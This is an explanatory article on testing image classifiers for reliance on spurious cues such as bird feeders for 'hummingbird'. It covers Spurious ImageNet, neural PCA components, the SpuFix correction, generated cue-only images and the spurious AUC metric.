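# Testing image classifiers for spurious cues with real photographs, masks and heatmaps

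## Spurious cues and the ways to test for them

An image classifier is a program that picks, from a fixed list of classes, the one a photograph most probably shows. It learns the classes from labelled examples, and it can also learn to rely on things that often appear near the object. Hummingbirds, which people often photograph at feeders, are a well-documented example. In ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder and another 15% show part of one. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) gathered photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four different ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". Two of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, and they were still labelled "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

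Neuhaus and colleagues chose these pictures because all four classifiers got them wrong, so the pictures show that the fault exists but not how common it is. Their appendix has a fairer sample of ten feeder photographs, which they collected without consulting any model. One of the four classifiers labelled six of the ten "hummingbird". The sample is small, and this classifier was the least accurate of the four on ordinary photographs, so a better one might well make the mistake less often.

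A cue is something in a photograph that often appears with an object but isn't part of it. A feeder is a harmless example. A cue-only photograph shows the cue without the object. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, lists medical models that diagnosed pneumonia or dementia partly from hospital identifiers or image quality, and image classifiers that relied on a tag the photographer had embedded in the picture.

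### From photograph to class probability

A classifier of the usual kind first turns the photograph into a long list of numbers, its features. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them in its next-to-last layer. For each class the network also holds one weight per feature. It multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

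Here $x$ is the photograph, $\phi_j(x)$ its $j$-th feature, $w_{kj}$ the weight of that feature for class $k$, and $b_k$ the constant. The total $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$, a score with no fixed scale. To get probabilities, the network raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

That quotient is the class probability. The 1,000 class probabilities add up to one, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest.

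Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a photograph a logit of 5 for "hummingbird" and 0 for every other class. The probability of "hummingbird" is then about 13%. If a feeder in the picture adds 3 to the "hummingbird" logit, the probability rises to about 75%. The probability depends only on the logits, so it would rise by the same amount if the extra 3 points came from a beak instead of a piece of red plastic.

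An ordinary ImageNet classifier cannot answer "none of these", because its probabilities must add up to one. ImageNet-1k has no class for bird feeders, so the classifier must give a wrong answer for a photograph of an empty feeder. The fault is in how much probability it assigns to "hummingbird".

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Developers normally test a classifier on photographs that they held back from training. They split one large collection at random, so the test photographs contain the same patterns as the training photographs, including that hummingbirds often appear at feeders.

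Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules score equally well on test images with the same layout, so you can't tell from the score which one the network has learned. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

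*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for full-sized models. It compares two classifiers that both detect glasses with strong accuracy and finds that they rely on different features, including quite distinct spurious patterns. It also reports that a search for spurious cues explains less when a classifier is poor, as its dog-breed classifier was, because many errors then come from underfitting or confusion between classes.

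In the ImageNet training set, hummingbird feeders appear only in photographs labelled "hummingbird". A classifier that applies this label whenever it detects a hummingbird or a feeder therefore loses no accuracy on similar test photographs, and it may get a few more right where the bird is blurred. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that monitoring test performance will not reveal this fault, and that it is likely to surface only after deployment.

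Adding a few empty feeders to the test set would not help much either, so long as one looks only at the overall error rate. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, work out the reason for vision-language models, which take an image and a text question and answer in text. Let $\beta$ be the share of object-free photographs that show the cue. The overall rate of false sightings is then

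$$h = (1-\beta)\,h_{\text{neither}} + \beta\,h_{\text{cue}}$$

where $h_{\text{cue}}$ is the rate on cue-only photographs and $h_{\text{neither}}$ the rate on photographs with neither object nor cue. If one object-free photograph in a thousand shows a feeder, and the model sees a hummingbird in 60% of those, the feeders add 0.06 percentage points to the total. To see the fault one has to look at the cue-only photographs separately.

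### Correlated, spurious and harmful features

Neuhaus and colleagues concede that spurious features are difficult to define properly, and they build their definition from two sets. $C_k$ is the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, such as a hummingbird. $S$ is the set of all images that show a feature $s$, such as a feeder. The feature is *correlated* with the class when some images show both ($C_k \cap S$ is not empty) and some show the feature without the object ($S \setminus C_k$ is not empty). Taken literally, this condition is very weak, because one photograph of each kind would satisfy it and sky would correlate with nearly everything. The definition therefore depends on the wording that accompanies the formula, which says that the feature occurs frequently with the object but does not imply it.

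A correlated feature becomes *spurious* when the classifier learns it as a feature of the class. Correlation in the photographs is a poor guide to whether a particular classifier has done this. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, found that a model can ignore a strong correlation, and that some models rely on objects that are almost uncorrelated with their target. Measuring the correlation, for example by counting feeders in the training set, therefore can't replace testing the classifier.

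A spurious feature is *harmful* when it is enough by itself to make the classifier predict the class with the object absent. Many spurious features are not harmful in this sense. People use context too, and a viewer who sees a blur beside a feeder can reasonably guess that it is a hummingbird. The definition is narrow, so a classifier that misses hummingbirds whenever the feeder is absent may do damage without meeting it. Harm is also a matter of degree, as in the case of six photographs out of ten, so the experiments report rates and probabilities.

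The harm takes two forms. One is a *spurious class extension*, in which the classifier predicts class $k$ on all of $C_k \cup S$ instead of only on $C_k$. For example, it labels feeders with no birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as a freight car, and eucalyptus leaves as a koala.

A *spurious shared feature* is a cue that appears with two classes, but more often with one than the other. In ImageNet, jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. The classifier associates the jets with "fireboat" and so mislabels many fountains as fireboats. In set terms, it predicts class $k$ on $C_l \cap S$, where the correct class is $l$. This error can lower the ordinary test score because the test set includes fountains with jets, but one cannot identify the cause from the score.

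A single cue can do both kinds of harm. A classifier may label an empty feeder "hummingbird", and it may also give that label to a bee on a feeder instead of recognizing the bee. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the bee's mislabeling to the flower-like parts of hummingbird feeders, since flowers are a cue for both bees and hummingbirds.

### Sufficient and needed

Geirhos and colleagues recall two well-known failures involving grass. Classifiers miss a cow on a beach, where the usual grass is missing, and a network may label a lush hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Grass is a *needed* cue in the first case, because recognition of the object drops without it, and a *sufficient* cue in the second, because it triggers the class by itself.

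Testing whether a cue is needed and whether it is sufficient takes four groups of photographs: object and cue together, object alone, cue alone, and neither. The tester records how often the classifier outputs the object's label for each group. Comparing "object and cue" with "object alone" shows whether the cue is needed, because only the cue differs. Comparing "cue alone" with "neither" shows whether the cue is sufficient. The "neither" group is necessary because a classifier that labels every photograph "hummingbird" would also give that label to a feeder alone, even if the feeder had no effect. Plumb and colleagues call the two differences the recall gap and the hallucination gap, and Hosseini and colleagues use the same pair under other names.

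The table compares an invented hummingbird classifier with a real classifier that Plumb and colleagues trained to detect tennis rackets, where the spurious cue is a person. The figures for the real classifier come from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with an outline around every object.

| Share of photographs in which the classifier names the object | Invented classifier: hummingbird, feeder | Plumb and colleagues: tennis racket, person |
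|---|---|---|
| Object and cue | 96% | 86.6% |
| Object alone | 94% | 41.2% |
| Cue alone | 60% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1% | 0% |
| Is the cue needed? (first row minus second) | 2 points | 45.4 points |
| Is the cue sufficient? (third row minus fourth) | 59 points | 0.5 points |

The invented classifier works like an "or". It reports a hummingbird when the photo shows one, and more than half the time when the photo shows only a feeder. Anyone who tested it only by removing feeders from photos of hummingbirds would miss this flaw. The racket classifier is closer to an "and". It misses more than half of the rackets that nobody is holding, but it almost never reports a racket when the photo shows a person without one.

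Even a small gap can matter a good deal where scenes with the cue but not the object are common. The racket classifier is wrong on only half a percent of COCO images that show people without rackets, but there are so many of these images that they account for roughly 40% of its errors.

The two comparisons can also identify different cues for the same class. Hosseini and colleagues tested a list of candidate cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes. For each cue, they ranked photographs by how strongly it appeared and compared the 50 at the top with the 50 at the bottom. For hummingbirds in LLaVA, a vision-language model, recognition fell most when the feeder was absent, by 6.7 points, while false sightings rose most when a petal was present, by 32.7 points. Both figures are probably somewhat high because each is the largest from its list, but the difference between them is large.

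The terms *probability of necessity* and *probability of sufficiency* come from the theory of causation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) applies them to text. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, among examples that have both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. The paper defines both for the true label; replacing the true label with the classifier's answer gives the image tests described here. Removing a cue from photographs of the object, however cleanly, therefore tests only whether the cue is necessary.

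These definitions involve changing one thing in a single example, whereas the table compares different photographs. Plumb and colleagues note that natural photographs from two groups probably differ in other ways too. For example, rackets without people may be smaller or half hidden in a bag. So they also covered the people in racket photographs with grey boxes, and the classifier's answer changed 63% of the time. This keeps the rest of the scene fixed, but the edited image is no longer a real photograph.

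Sufficiency tests also have a weakness: their results depend on the choice of cue-only examples. Joshi and colleagues show this in a language task where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model tends to answer "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words. On high-overlap pairs where the right answer was "no", the same model scored 56.2% on one set of examples and 93.6% on another. The harder set also required grammar that was rare in training, so its lower score reflected both reliance on word overlap and unfamiliarity with the grammar.

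Researchers try to measure these quantities with three kinds of test. Cue-only photographs measure sufficiency directly, because they belong to the "cue alone" group without any editing. Masks mark the pixels that belong to the object or to the cue, so an experimenter can corrupt or delete one of the two and record how the classifier's answer changes. Heatmaps are overlays that are meant to show which pixels mattered to an answer. They leave the photograph unchanged, and a person judges from the highlighted area whether the classifier used the cue.

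### What "out-of-distribution" means for a cue-only photograph

Papers often describe cue-only photographs as out-of-distribution, a phrase with no agreed definition. Geirhos and colleagues use it for any test data that differ systematically from the training data, which includes every photograph of an empty feeder. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) uses it more strictly, for images of something for which the classifier has no class. It calls these images *spurious* if they contain the cue, like a boat on water shown to a classifier whose only classes are waterbirds and landbirds, and conventional if they don't, like a cat indoors.

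The difference matters when screening out strange inputs before the classifier answers. Ming and colleagues trained a classifier on waterbirds and landbirds, with 70% of each on the matching background, and set a standard detector to let through 95% of ordinary bird photographs. It also let through 37% of the conventional outsiders and 74% of the empty land and water scenes. The classifier labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird", compared with the 50% expected by chance. The share of empty scenes let through rose from 60% to 74% when the link between bird and background in training was stronger, but results varied by about 12 points between runs, so this rise is less certain than the contrast between the two kinds of image.

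In the stricter sense, whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the list of classes. An empty feeder is out-of-distribution for ImageNet-1k but not for ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 21,000 classes that includes bird feeders. A fountain with a water jet is cue-only for the class "fireboat", but it is not out-of-distribution for ImageNet-1k, which has a class for fountains.

Testing a classifier on a photograph of an empty feeder is fair even though none of its classes is the right answer. To pass, the classifier only has to give "hummingbird" a low probability, clearly lower than in photographs of hummingbirds, and it can do that by spreading its probability over the other 999 classes. The photographs of the fountain and of the bee on the feeder do have right answers, so they don't raise this concern.

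## Spurious ImageNet: finding the cues and collecting the photographs

Testing a classifier with cue-only photographs requires knowing the cue first. Some cues are easy to guess, such as a feeder for "hummingbird", but ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, and few people would guess graffiti for "freight car". Neuhaus and colleagues therefore take their candidates from a trained classifier. They break each class's logit into parts, have people look at what raises each part, and then search a large photo collection for pictures that show the cue without the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, contains 7,500 real photographs covering 100 classes.

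### Splitting the logit into components

The procedure stops just before the classifier adds up the weighted features of a class, and keeps them as a list:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For "hummingbird" in a ResNet-50, the list has 2,048 numbers, each the amount that one feature adds to the "hummingbird" logit.

These lists differ from one hummingbird photograph to the next, and photographs taken at feeders tend to differ from the rest in a similar way. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. The researchers apply it to the lists of all training photographs of one class and call the result neural PCA. Let $I_k$ be the set of training photographs of class $k$, $\bar\psi_k$ their average list, and $d(x) = \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k$ the difference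 between one photograph's list and that average. The method starts from the matrix

$$C = \sum_{x \in I_k} d(x)\,d(x)^T$$

The eigenvectors of $C$, written $v_1, v_2, \dots$, are directions of length one at right angles to each other. Each is a component, a fixed mixture of the original features. The contribution of component $l$ to the logit is

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big(v_l \cdot d(x)\big)$$

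The second factor measures how far the photograph lies from the class average in the direction $v_l$. The first is the sum of the entries of $v_l$, and it converts that distance into logit points. The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up exactly to the logit:

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

The constant $c_k$ is the average logit of the class's training photographs.

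Suppose a network has only two features, and a photograph's weighted features lie 1 and 3 points above the class average, so that its logit is 4 points above average. Let the components be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. The photograph then lies 3 units along the first and $-1$ unit along the second. The entries of the components sum to 1.4 and 0.2, so the contributions are 4.2 and $-0.2$, which also add up to 4. The first component accounts for nearly all of the difference, although neither feature does so alone.

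For "hummingbird", component 2 corresponds to the feeder. If the component has a value of 3 for a photograph, it raises the logit by 3 compared with an average training photograph of a hummingbird.

The comparison with the average also prevents the method from finding a cue that is equally strong in every training photograph. Such a cue would not vary, so it would be part of the constant and no component would represent it. The method suits cues that appear in part of a class, and Neuhaus and colleagues say they are mainly interested in classes where the cue affects only a small portion of the training set.

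### An image synthesised from grey

A component is a list of 2,048 numbers, and nobody can tell what it represents by reading them. One way to find out is to look at the training photographs with the highest values for that component. But the top photographs for the feeder component show both feeders and hummingbirds, so you can't tell from them which of the two raises the value.

The researchers therefore also synthesise an image for each component. They begin with a uniformly grey picture $g$ and look for the change $\delta$ to its pixels that raises the component most:

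$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \underset{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}{\arg\max}\; \alpha_l^{(k)}(g + \delta)$$

The search starts from a grey image, which is neutral. Starting from a training photograph would mostly strengthen what the photograph already contained. The search takes 200 steps, and the square root of the summed squared changes to the image's values can be at most 30. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, that is about 0.08 per value if the change is spread evenly.

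For component 2 of "hummingbird", the search turns the grey image into a picture of a feeder with no bird. The researchers then check the probability that the classifier gives "hummingbird" for this picture. Because the search increased only the component and did not optimize this probability directly, a high value suggests that the feeder alone may be enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird".

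The synthesised picture is only suggestive evidence, because it can exaggerate the cue. For the class "racket", where the cue is a tennis court with a player, the synthesised picture reaches a component value of 17.8, while the highest value among the training photographs is 7.5. A classifier might predict "racket" at 17.8 but not at values that occur in real scenes, and only real photographs can test this.

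The synthesis works only with an adversarially robust model, which is trained to give the same answer under small worst-case changes to the pixels. In an ordinary network, many tiny pixel changes can add up to a very high component value, and the resulting picture looks like noise to a person. Robust training makes the network insensitive to such changes, so the search can raise the component value only by adding something visible, such as the outline and colour of a feeder.

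The whole list of cues comes from the robust ResNet-50, which classifies 57.4% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly, against 84.4% for ConvNeXt-B, an ordinary network also used in the study. The list can therefore include cues that better classifiers ignore and miss cues that only better classifiers rely on. The later search for photographs catches the ignored cues, since it checks other classifiers too, but it can't recover the missing ones.

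### Labelling the components

For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers synthesised an image for each of the 128 components with the most variation, then kept the ten components whose images received the highest probability for the class. Inspecting all 2,048 components per class would be impractical and unnecessary, because the variation falls off quickly after the first few.

A machine-learning researcher then judged these ten components. For each one, the researcher saw the synthesised image and the five training photographs with the highest values for that component. Each of the six pictures had a heatmap below it, made with Grad-CAM, which used the network's gradients to highlight the regions that raised the component's value. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the synthesised image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs contained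 that thing, and the heatmaps highlighted mostly areas off the object.

The labeller took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and marked 337 of the 10,000 components. A second person reviewed only these and removed the ones on which the two disagreed, which left 322 cues in 233 classes. This review could remove false finds but couldn't show how many cues the first labeller had missed. The procedure found nothing in the other 767 classes, which is weak evidence that they have no harmful cue.

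Heatmaps help to find the cues, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them. A misleading heatmap could make a labeller reject a real cue or accept a false one. It can't affect how a classifier performs on the finished photographs, because that depends on the class probabilities and on what two people saw in the pictures.

### Collecting the photographs

For the photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues turned to OpenImages, a public collection of about nine million pictures. They used it twice, with different rules.

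To illustrate a class's cues, the researchers took the 625 highest-ranking photographs that the robust model assigned to that class. They kept those that showed no object of the class but that three ordinary classifiers (ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B) also assigned to it. Depending on the class, between 77 ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car") photographs remained. These counts are not failure rates, because the 625 also included photographs of actual hummingbirds and freight cars. They show that the robust model's cues can also mislead much more accurate classifiers, for some classes in dozens of photographs. OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, and many of the 77 photographs showed red flowers, so the researchers added feeder photographs from a text search on Flickr.

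The rule for the dataset was looser. The researchers chose 100 of the 322 cues, at most one per class. For each cue, they took the OpenImages photographs that at least two of the four classifiers assigned to the class and sorted them by the value of the component. Two people then went through the top of the list and labeled each photograph as containing the object, only the cue, or neither the object nor anything close to the cue. A photograph entered the dataset only if both chose "only the cue", and collection stopped at 75 photographs per class.

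Unlike earlier methods, this approach doesn't require the laborious work of outlining the object or the cue pixel by pixel. It also avoids the side effects of editing the photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that cutting an object out along its outline leaves a hole of the same shape, which the classifier may recognise. Covering the object with a plain box hides its shape but can also hide much of the scene.

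The drawback is that the cue is not fully isolated. Nobody controls what else the photographs contain, and a component can respond to several things at once. The "hummingbird" photographs show red flowers as well as feeders, so when a classifier fails on them, we can't tell which of the two misled it.

### The effect of selecting photographs by failure

The researchers kept only photographs that had already fooled at least two of the four selecting classifiers, so the share of failures on this set is weak evidence of how often an ordinary photograph of a feeder would fool a classifier. Those four classifiers must have an average failure rate of at least 50% on the set, because at least two of them fail on every photograph.

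The rule can also distort comparisons between classifiers. Suppose four classifiers each label 20% of empty feeders "hummingbird", and their mistakes are independent. About 18% of feeder photographs then fool at least two of them. On those photographs, each of the four fails 54% of the time, while a fifth classifier with the same weakness still fails 20% of the time. The fifth appears far better only because its mistakes weren't used to select the photographs.

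Real classifiers make many of the same mistakes, which changes this calculation. If the same feeders fooled every classifier, all five would fail on all the selected photographs. As the mistakes overlap more, the newcomer's unfair advantage shrinks, and the set overstates every classifier's natural failure rate by more.

In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024), MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues ran four classifiers on the Spurious ImageNet photographs of six classes: hummingbird, freight car, fireboat, gondola, flagpole and koala. The robust ResNet-50, which had helped to select the photographs, gave the wrong class for 84% of them on average. The other three classifiers, which had not been used in the selection, gave the wrong class for between 58% and 69%. These were two ordinary versions of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a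 network with a different design.

Part of this gap is probably real, since the robust model is a much weaker classifier. But the selection was also biased against it in two ways, because its predictions helped decide which photographs were included and its component values determined the ranking. Classifiers that were not used in the selection still had failure rates of 58% or more, which shows that the selection did not create the problem. However, these six classes are among the clearest in the dataset, and the other 94 may well have lower failure rates.

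All four classifiers used for the selection are convolutional networks, which build up features from small patches of the image. If networks of this type share mistakes, the selection favours vision transformers in any comparison between the two types.

To compare classifiers more fairly, one can remove part of the handicap afterwards. For example, one can test ConvNeXt-B only on photographs that fooled at least two of the other three selecting classifiers, so that its own result doesn't affect the selection. This isn't enough for the robust model, because its component values still determine which photographs rank high.

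Even with that remedy, the set is still a collection of hard cases, so it can be used to test whether a classifier relies on a cue but not to estimate how often the mistake will occur in use.

### SpuFix, and thirty photographs without a filter

Since the procedure expresses the feeder's contribution as a number, one can subtract it. Neuhaus and colleagues call this correction SpuFix. Let $\mathcal{S}_k$ be the set of spurious components of class $k$, and let $[a]_+$ stand for $a$ when $a$ is positive and for zero otherwise. The corrected logit is

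$$\hat f_k(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \left[\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\right]_+$$

If the feeder component adds 4.2 points to the "hummingbird" logit, SpuFix subtracts 4.2 points. It leaves negative components unchanged, since negative values have a different meaning. The correction needs no retraining or new labels.

SpuFix caps the feeder's influence at the level of an average hummingbird photograph rather than removing it entirely, because a component value of zero means the class average, and some of the training photographs behind that average contain feeders. The cap also lowers the hummingbird score when a real hummingbird sits on the feeder, so the classifier then has to recognize the bird through the other components. In most cases it evidently does, as ordinary accuracy falls by 0.6 points for the robust model and by no more than 0.1 for most others.

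Other classifiers have different features, so the robust model's components mean nothing in them. To transfer the correction, the researchers run both networks on the training photographs of the class. In the second network they look for the direction whose values rise and fall most closely with the feeder component of the first. If $\tilde d(x)$ is a photograph's difference from the class average in the second network, a weighted sum, scaled to length one, gives this direction:

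$$b_l = \frac{B_l}{\|B_l\|_2}, \qquad B_l = \sum_{x \in I_k} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)\,\tilde d(x)$$

The sum $B_l$ adds up how far each photograph departs from the average in the second network, with more weight on photographs where the first network detected more feeder. When a class has several cues, their directions may overlap, so the method separates them by least squares before removing the positive parts. When applied to the robust model itself, the formula returns the original components.

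The training photographs limit how closely the direction matches the cue. If birds at feeders usually hover in those photographs, for instance, the direction may capture hovering as well as the feeder, and the correction would then remove some evidence of the bird.

SpuFix improves results on Spurious ImageNet for every classifier with ImageNet-1k classes that the researchers tried, but this test is partly circular, because they ranked the photographs by component value and SpuFix works by cutting that same value. To find out whether the improvement holds elsewhere, they tested SpuFix on photographs collected without using any classifier or component value: the ten empty feeders already described, ten views of buildings on a canal without a gondola, and ten US flags without a flagpole.

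| Class and cue | Wrongly given the class | After SpuFix | Mean probability of the class | After SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird: bird feeder | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola: buildings and canal | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole: US flag | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

All these figures are for the robust ResNet-50. Before the correction, it failed on 21 of the 30 photographs, or 70%. On the Spurious ImageNet photographs of the same three classes, MaungMaung and colleagues measured a 97% failure rate for this model. The difference gives only a rough idea of how much the selection inflates the failure rate, because the "hummingbird" photographs in the dataset include flowers.

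Ten photographs per class are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. The 95% interval for six failures out of ten runs from about 31% to 83%, so the table can't show which of the three cues is the worst. Pooling the three classes and treating them as a single random sample narrows the interval to 52% to 83%. Even the lower end is far too high for pictures that don't contain the object. So the fault does not depend on the filter, at least for these three cues and this model.

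SpuFix removed 14 of the 21 errors. Some reduction was expected because SpuFix can only lower a class's own logit, so only the size of the reduction is informative. With only 21 errors, the share it removes could be between about 45% and 83%.

Three feeders were still classified as "hummingbird" after the correction. In two of them the probability had dropped from 99% to 10% and 18%, but no other class scored higher. In the third it fell only from 100% to 84%. When the prediction did change, the new one was usually wrong too. Feeders became "vase", "lipstick" or "red wine", and most of the flags became "parachute". ImageNet-1k has no class for a feeder or a flag, so correcting one class's logit cannot produce the right label.

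The check did not test the transferred version of SpuFix. The evidence that SpuFix helps other classifiers comes from photographs ranked by the same component that the transfer copies. It also covers three classes with strong cues, and results for weaker cues could be better or worse.

### Generating cue-only images instead

Real photographs limit the test to scenes that people happened to photograph, as the shortage of feeders in OpenImages shows. Image generators don't have this limit. The generators discussed here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains.

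Neuhaus and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They used a diffusion model to alter real photographs, increasing a chosen component while keeping each picture close to the original. For "freight car", the model added graffiti but no part of a freight car, and the prediction changed. The method still relied on gradients from the robust classifier, and it directly increased the class probability as well as the component, so the altered pictures serve more as illustrations than as an independent test.

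*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) avoids the need for a robust classifier by generating pictures with a diffusion model. The model tends to produce pictures that look like photographs, so the search no longer ends in noise-like images when the classifier is an ordinary one. With a suitable sampling method, the finished picture depends only on the starting noise and the text inputs. One can therefore calculate how a small change in these inputs would affect the classifier's response, and adjust them until the component is high.

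They applied this to cues from Spurious ImageNet, starting from photographs of other classes. To raise the main component of "great white shark", the method changed the surface of the water around a fireboat and around an alligator. The classifier labeled both pictures "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing resembled a shark. This is closer to a controlled experiment than collecting photographs is, because most of the scene stays the same while the cue changes. However, it covers only single pictures and doesn't provide an error rate.

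Augustin and colleagues also used real photographs to confirm failures they had first seen in generated images. Their search had produced an image of a spoon on a wooden table, which one classifier labelled "wooden spoon". They then looked for real photographs of the same scene in LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, and found that the classifier made the same mistake on them.

MaungMaung and colleagues generated whole sets of cue-only images for their six classes. They took six photographs per class from Spurious ImageNet and used them to retrain Stable Diffusion, a widely used public diffusion model, so that a made-up word in the text would call up the cue. The training minimised the sum

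$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LDM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}} + \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFSL}}$$

The first term measures how well the model reconstructs the six photographs. The second preserves the model's ability to generate ordinary pictures of the subject. The third compares the robust classifier's weighted features for the photographs with those for ordinary generated pictures, to keep the two apart. The researchers then generated 75 images per class, without picking the best, and counted how often four classifiers predicted the spurious class. The results below are averages over the six classes.

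| Classifier | Spurious ImageNet | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 65% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 69% | 83% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 91% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 58% | 92% |

The generated images misled every classifier more often than Spurious ImageNet did, with an average of 88% against 69%. The researchers take this as proof that their method complements Spurious ImageNet. The comparison is biased, however, because Stable Diffusion learned from six photographs per class that they had picked because all four classifiers failed on them, and they then tested the generated images on the same four classifiers. A fifth classifier would have given a fairer test. The vision transformer shows the effect most clearly. It was not used to select Spurious ImageNet, and it did best of the four on that dataset. Its failures did help to decide which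 photographs Stable Diffusion learned from, and it did worst on the generated images. For hummingbirds, its failure rate rose from 33% to 98%.

The new third term may not have contributed much either. Without it, the failure rate was 69% when the part of the model that processes the text was held fixed, and 91% when that part was trained too. With the term added, the rate was 94%, 88% or 84%, depending on the weight $\kappa$, so two of the three settings did worse than the 91% reached without it.

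A more basic uncertainty is whether the object is absent from the images. MaungMaung and colleagues looked through them by hand and noted artefacts, but they don't report how many, if any, contained a hummingbird or a koala. If a few did, the classifier was right about those images, but the table lists its answers as failures. For Spurious ImageNet, two people had to agree that the object was absent from each photograph.

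Ten people rated a mixture of real and generated pictures for naturalness, and the generated ones looked less realistic to them. On average, 46% of the raters gave the top mark to a real picture and 20% gave it to a generated one. A classifier may react to artefacts in the generated pictures rather than to the cue, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

The gain in control was also limited. When the researchers asked the retrained model for the red flower on a beach or in a market, the classifiers all predicted "hummingbird" only if the new background was blurred. When the scene was clearly visible, at most one classifier still made the mistake. The cue may be sufficient only against a plain background, or the model may have drawn the flower less faithfully in new surroundings.

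*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to vision-language models. It starts from a photograph without a certain object, such as a knife, which the model correctly says is absent. It represents the photograph as a list of numbers, then adjusts the list to make the model likely to say that the knife is present, while keeping the list close to the original and unlike the description of a knife. A diffusion model turns the new list into a picture, and a separate object detector discards the picture if it finds a knife.

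For the model Qwen2.5-VL, this succeeded with 2,816 of 9,423 photographs, or 30%. The pictures also misled models that were not used to make them, including GPT-4o in 66.5% of cases. Yazdan Parast and colleagues compared this with DASH, which searches for real photographs with the same effect. DASH has two versions, which together found 99 such photographs for Qwen2.5-VL in a collection of 118,000. That collection was small for DASH, which was built to search billions of web images. Still, the comparison shows that generation can produce many failures on demand. The 30% measures how often a deliberate search for failures succeeds, so it is an even less suitable estimate of everyday errors than a failure rate on Spurious ImageNet.

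Some of these pictures also stretch the idea of a cue. In one, the stem of a banana has come to look like a knife's edge. The stem resembles the object itself, whereas a feeder doesn't look like a hummingbird but tends to be near one. Forty people made more than 3,000 judgements about whether the objects were absent. Although the detector had passed every picture, people confirmed that the object was absent in 86% of judgements for the pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL and in 89% for those made for another model, LLaVA.

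## Spurious ImageNet: the score and what it shows

ImageNet's test set has 50 photographs of each class, and Spurious ImageNet adds 75 cue-only photographs for each of its 100 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues compare these two groups to measure how much a classifier relies on a cue. They record the probability the classifier assigns to the class for each photograph, and count how often a photograph of the object gets a higher probability than a cue-only photograph.

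### Computing the spurious AUC

Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the test photographs of class $k$ and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the cue-only photographs for that class. The spurious AUC is the share of pairs that the object wins:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[p_k(x_i) > p_k(z_j)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the object photograph has the higher probability, 0 when it has the lower one, and one half when the two are tied. With 50 photographs in one set and 75 in the other, there are 3,750 pairs. AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it also equals the area under a curve that statisticians use to judge detectors.

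Suppose a classifier gives three photographs of hummingbirds "hummingbird" probabilities of 95%, 80% and 40%, and three photographs of empty feeders 60%, 30% and 10%. The first two birds score higher than all three feeders, and the third scores higher than two of them. The bird scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is about 0.89.

A score of 1 means that every photograph of the object gets a higher probability than every cue-only photograph. Random probabilities would give a score of about 0.5. Below 0.5, cue-only photographs usually get the higher probability. The mAUC is the average score over the 100 classes.

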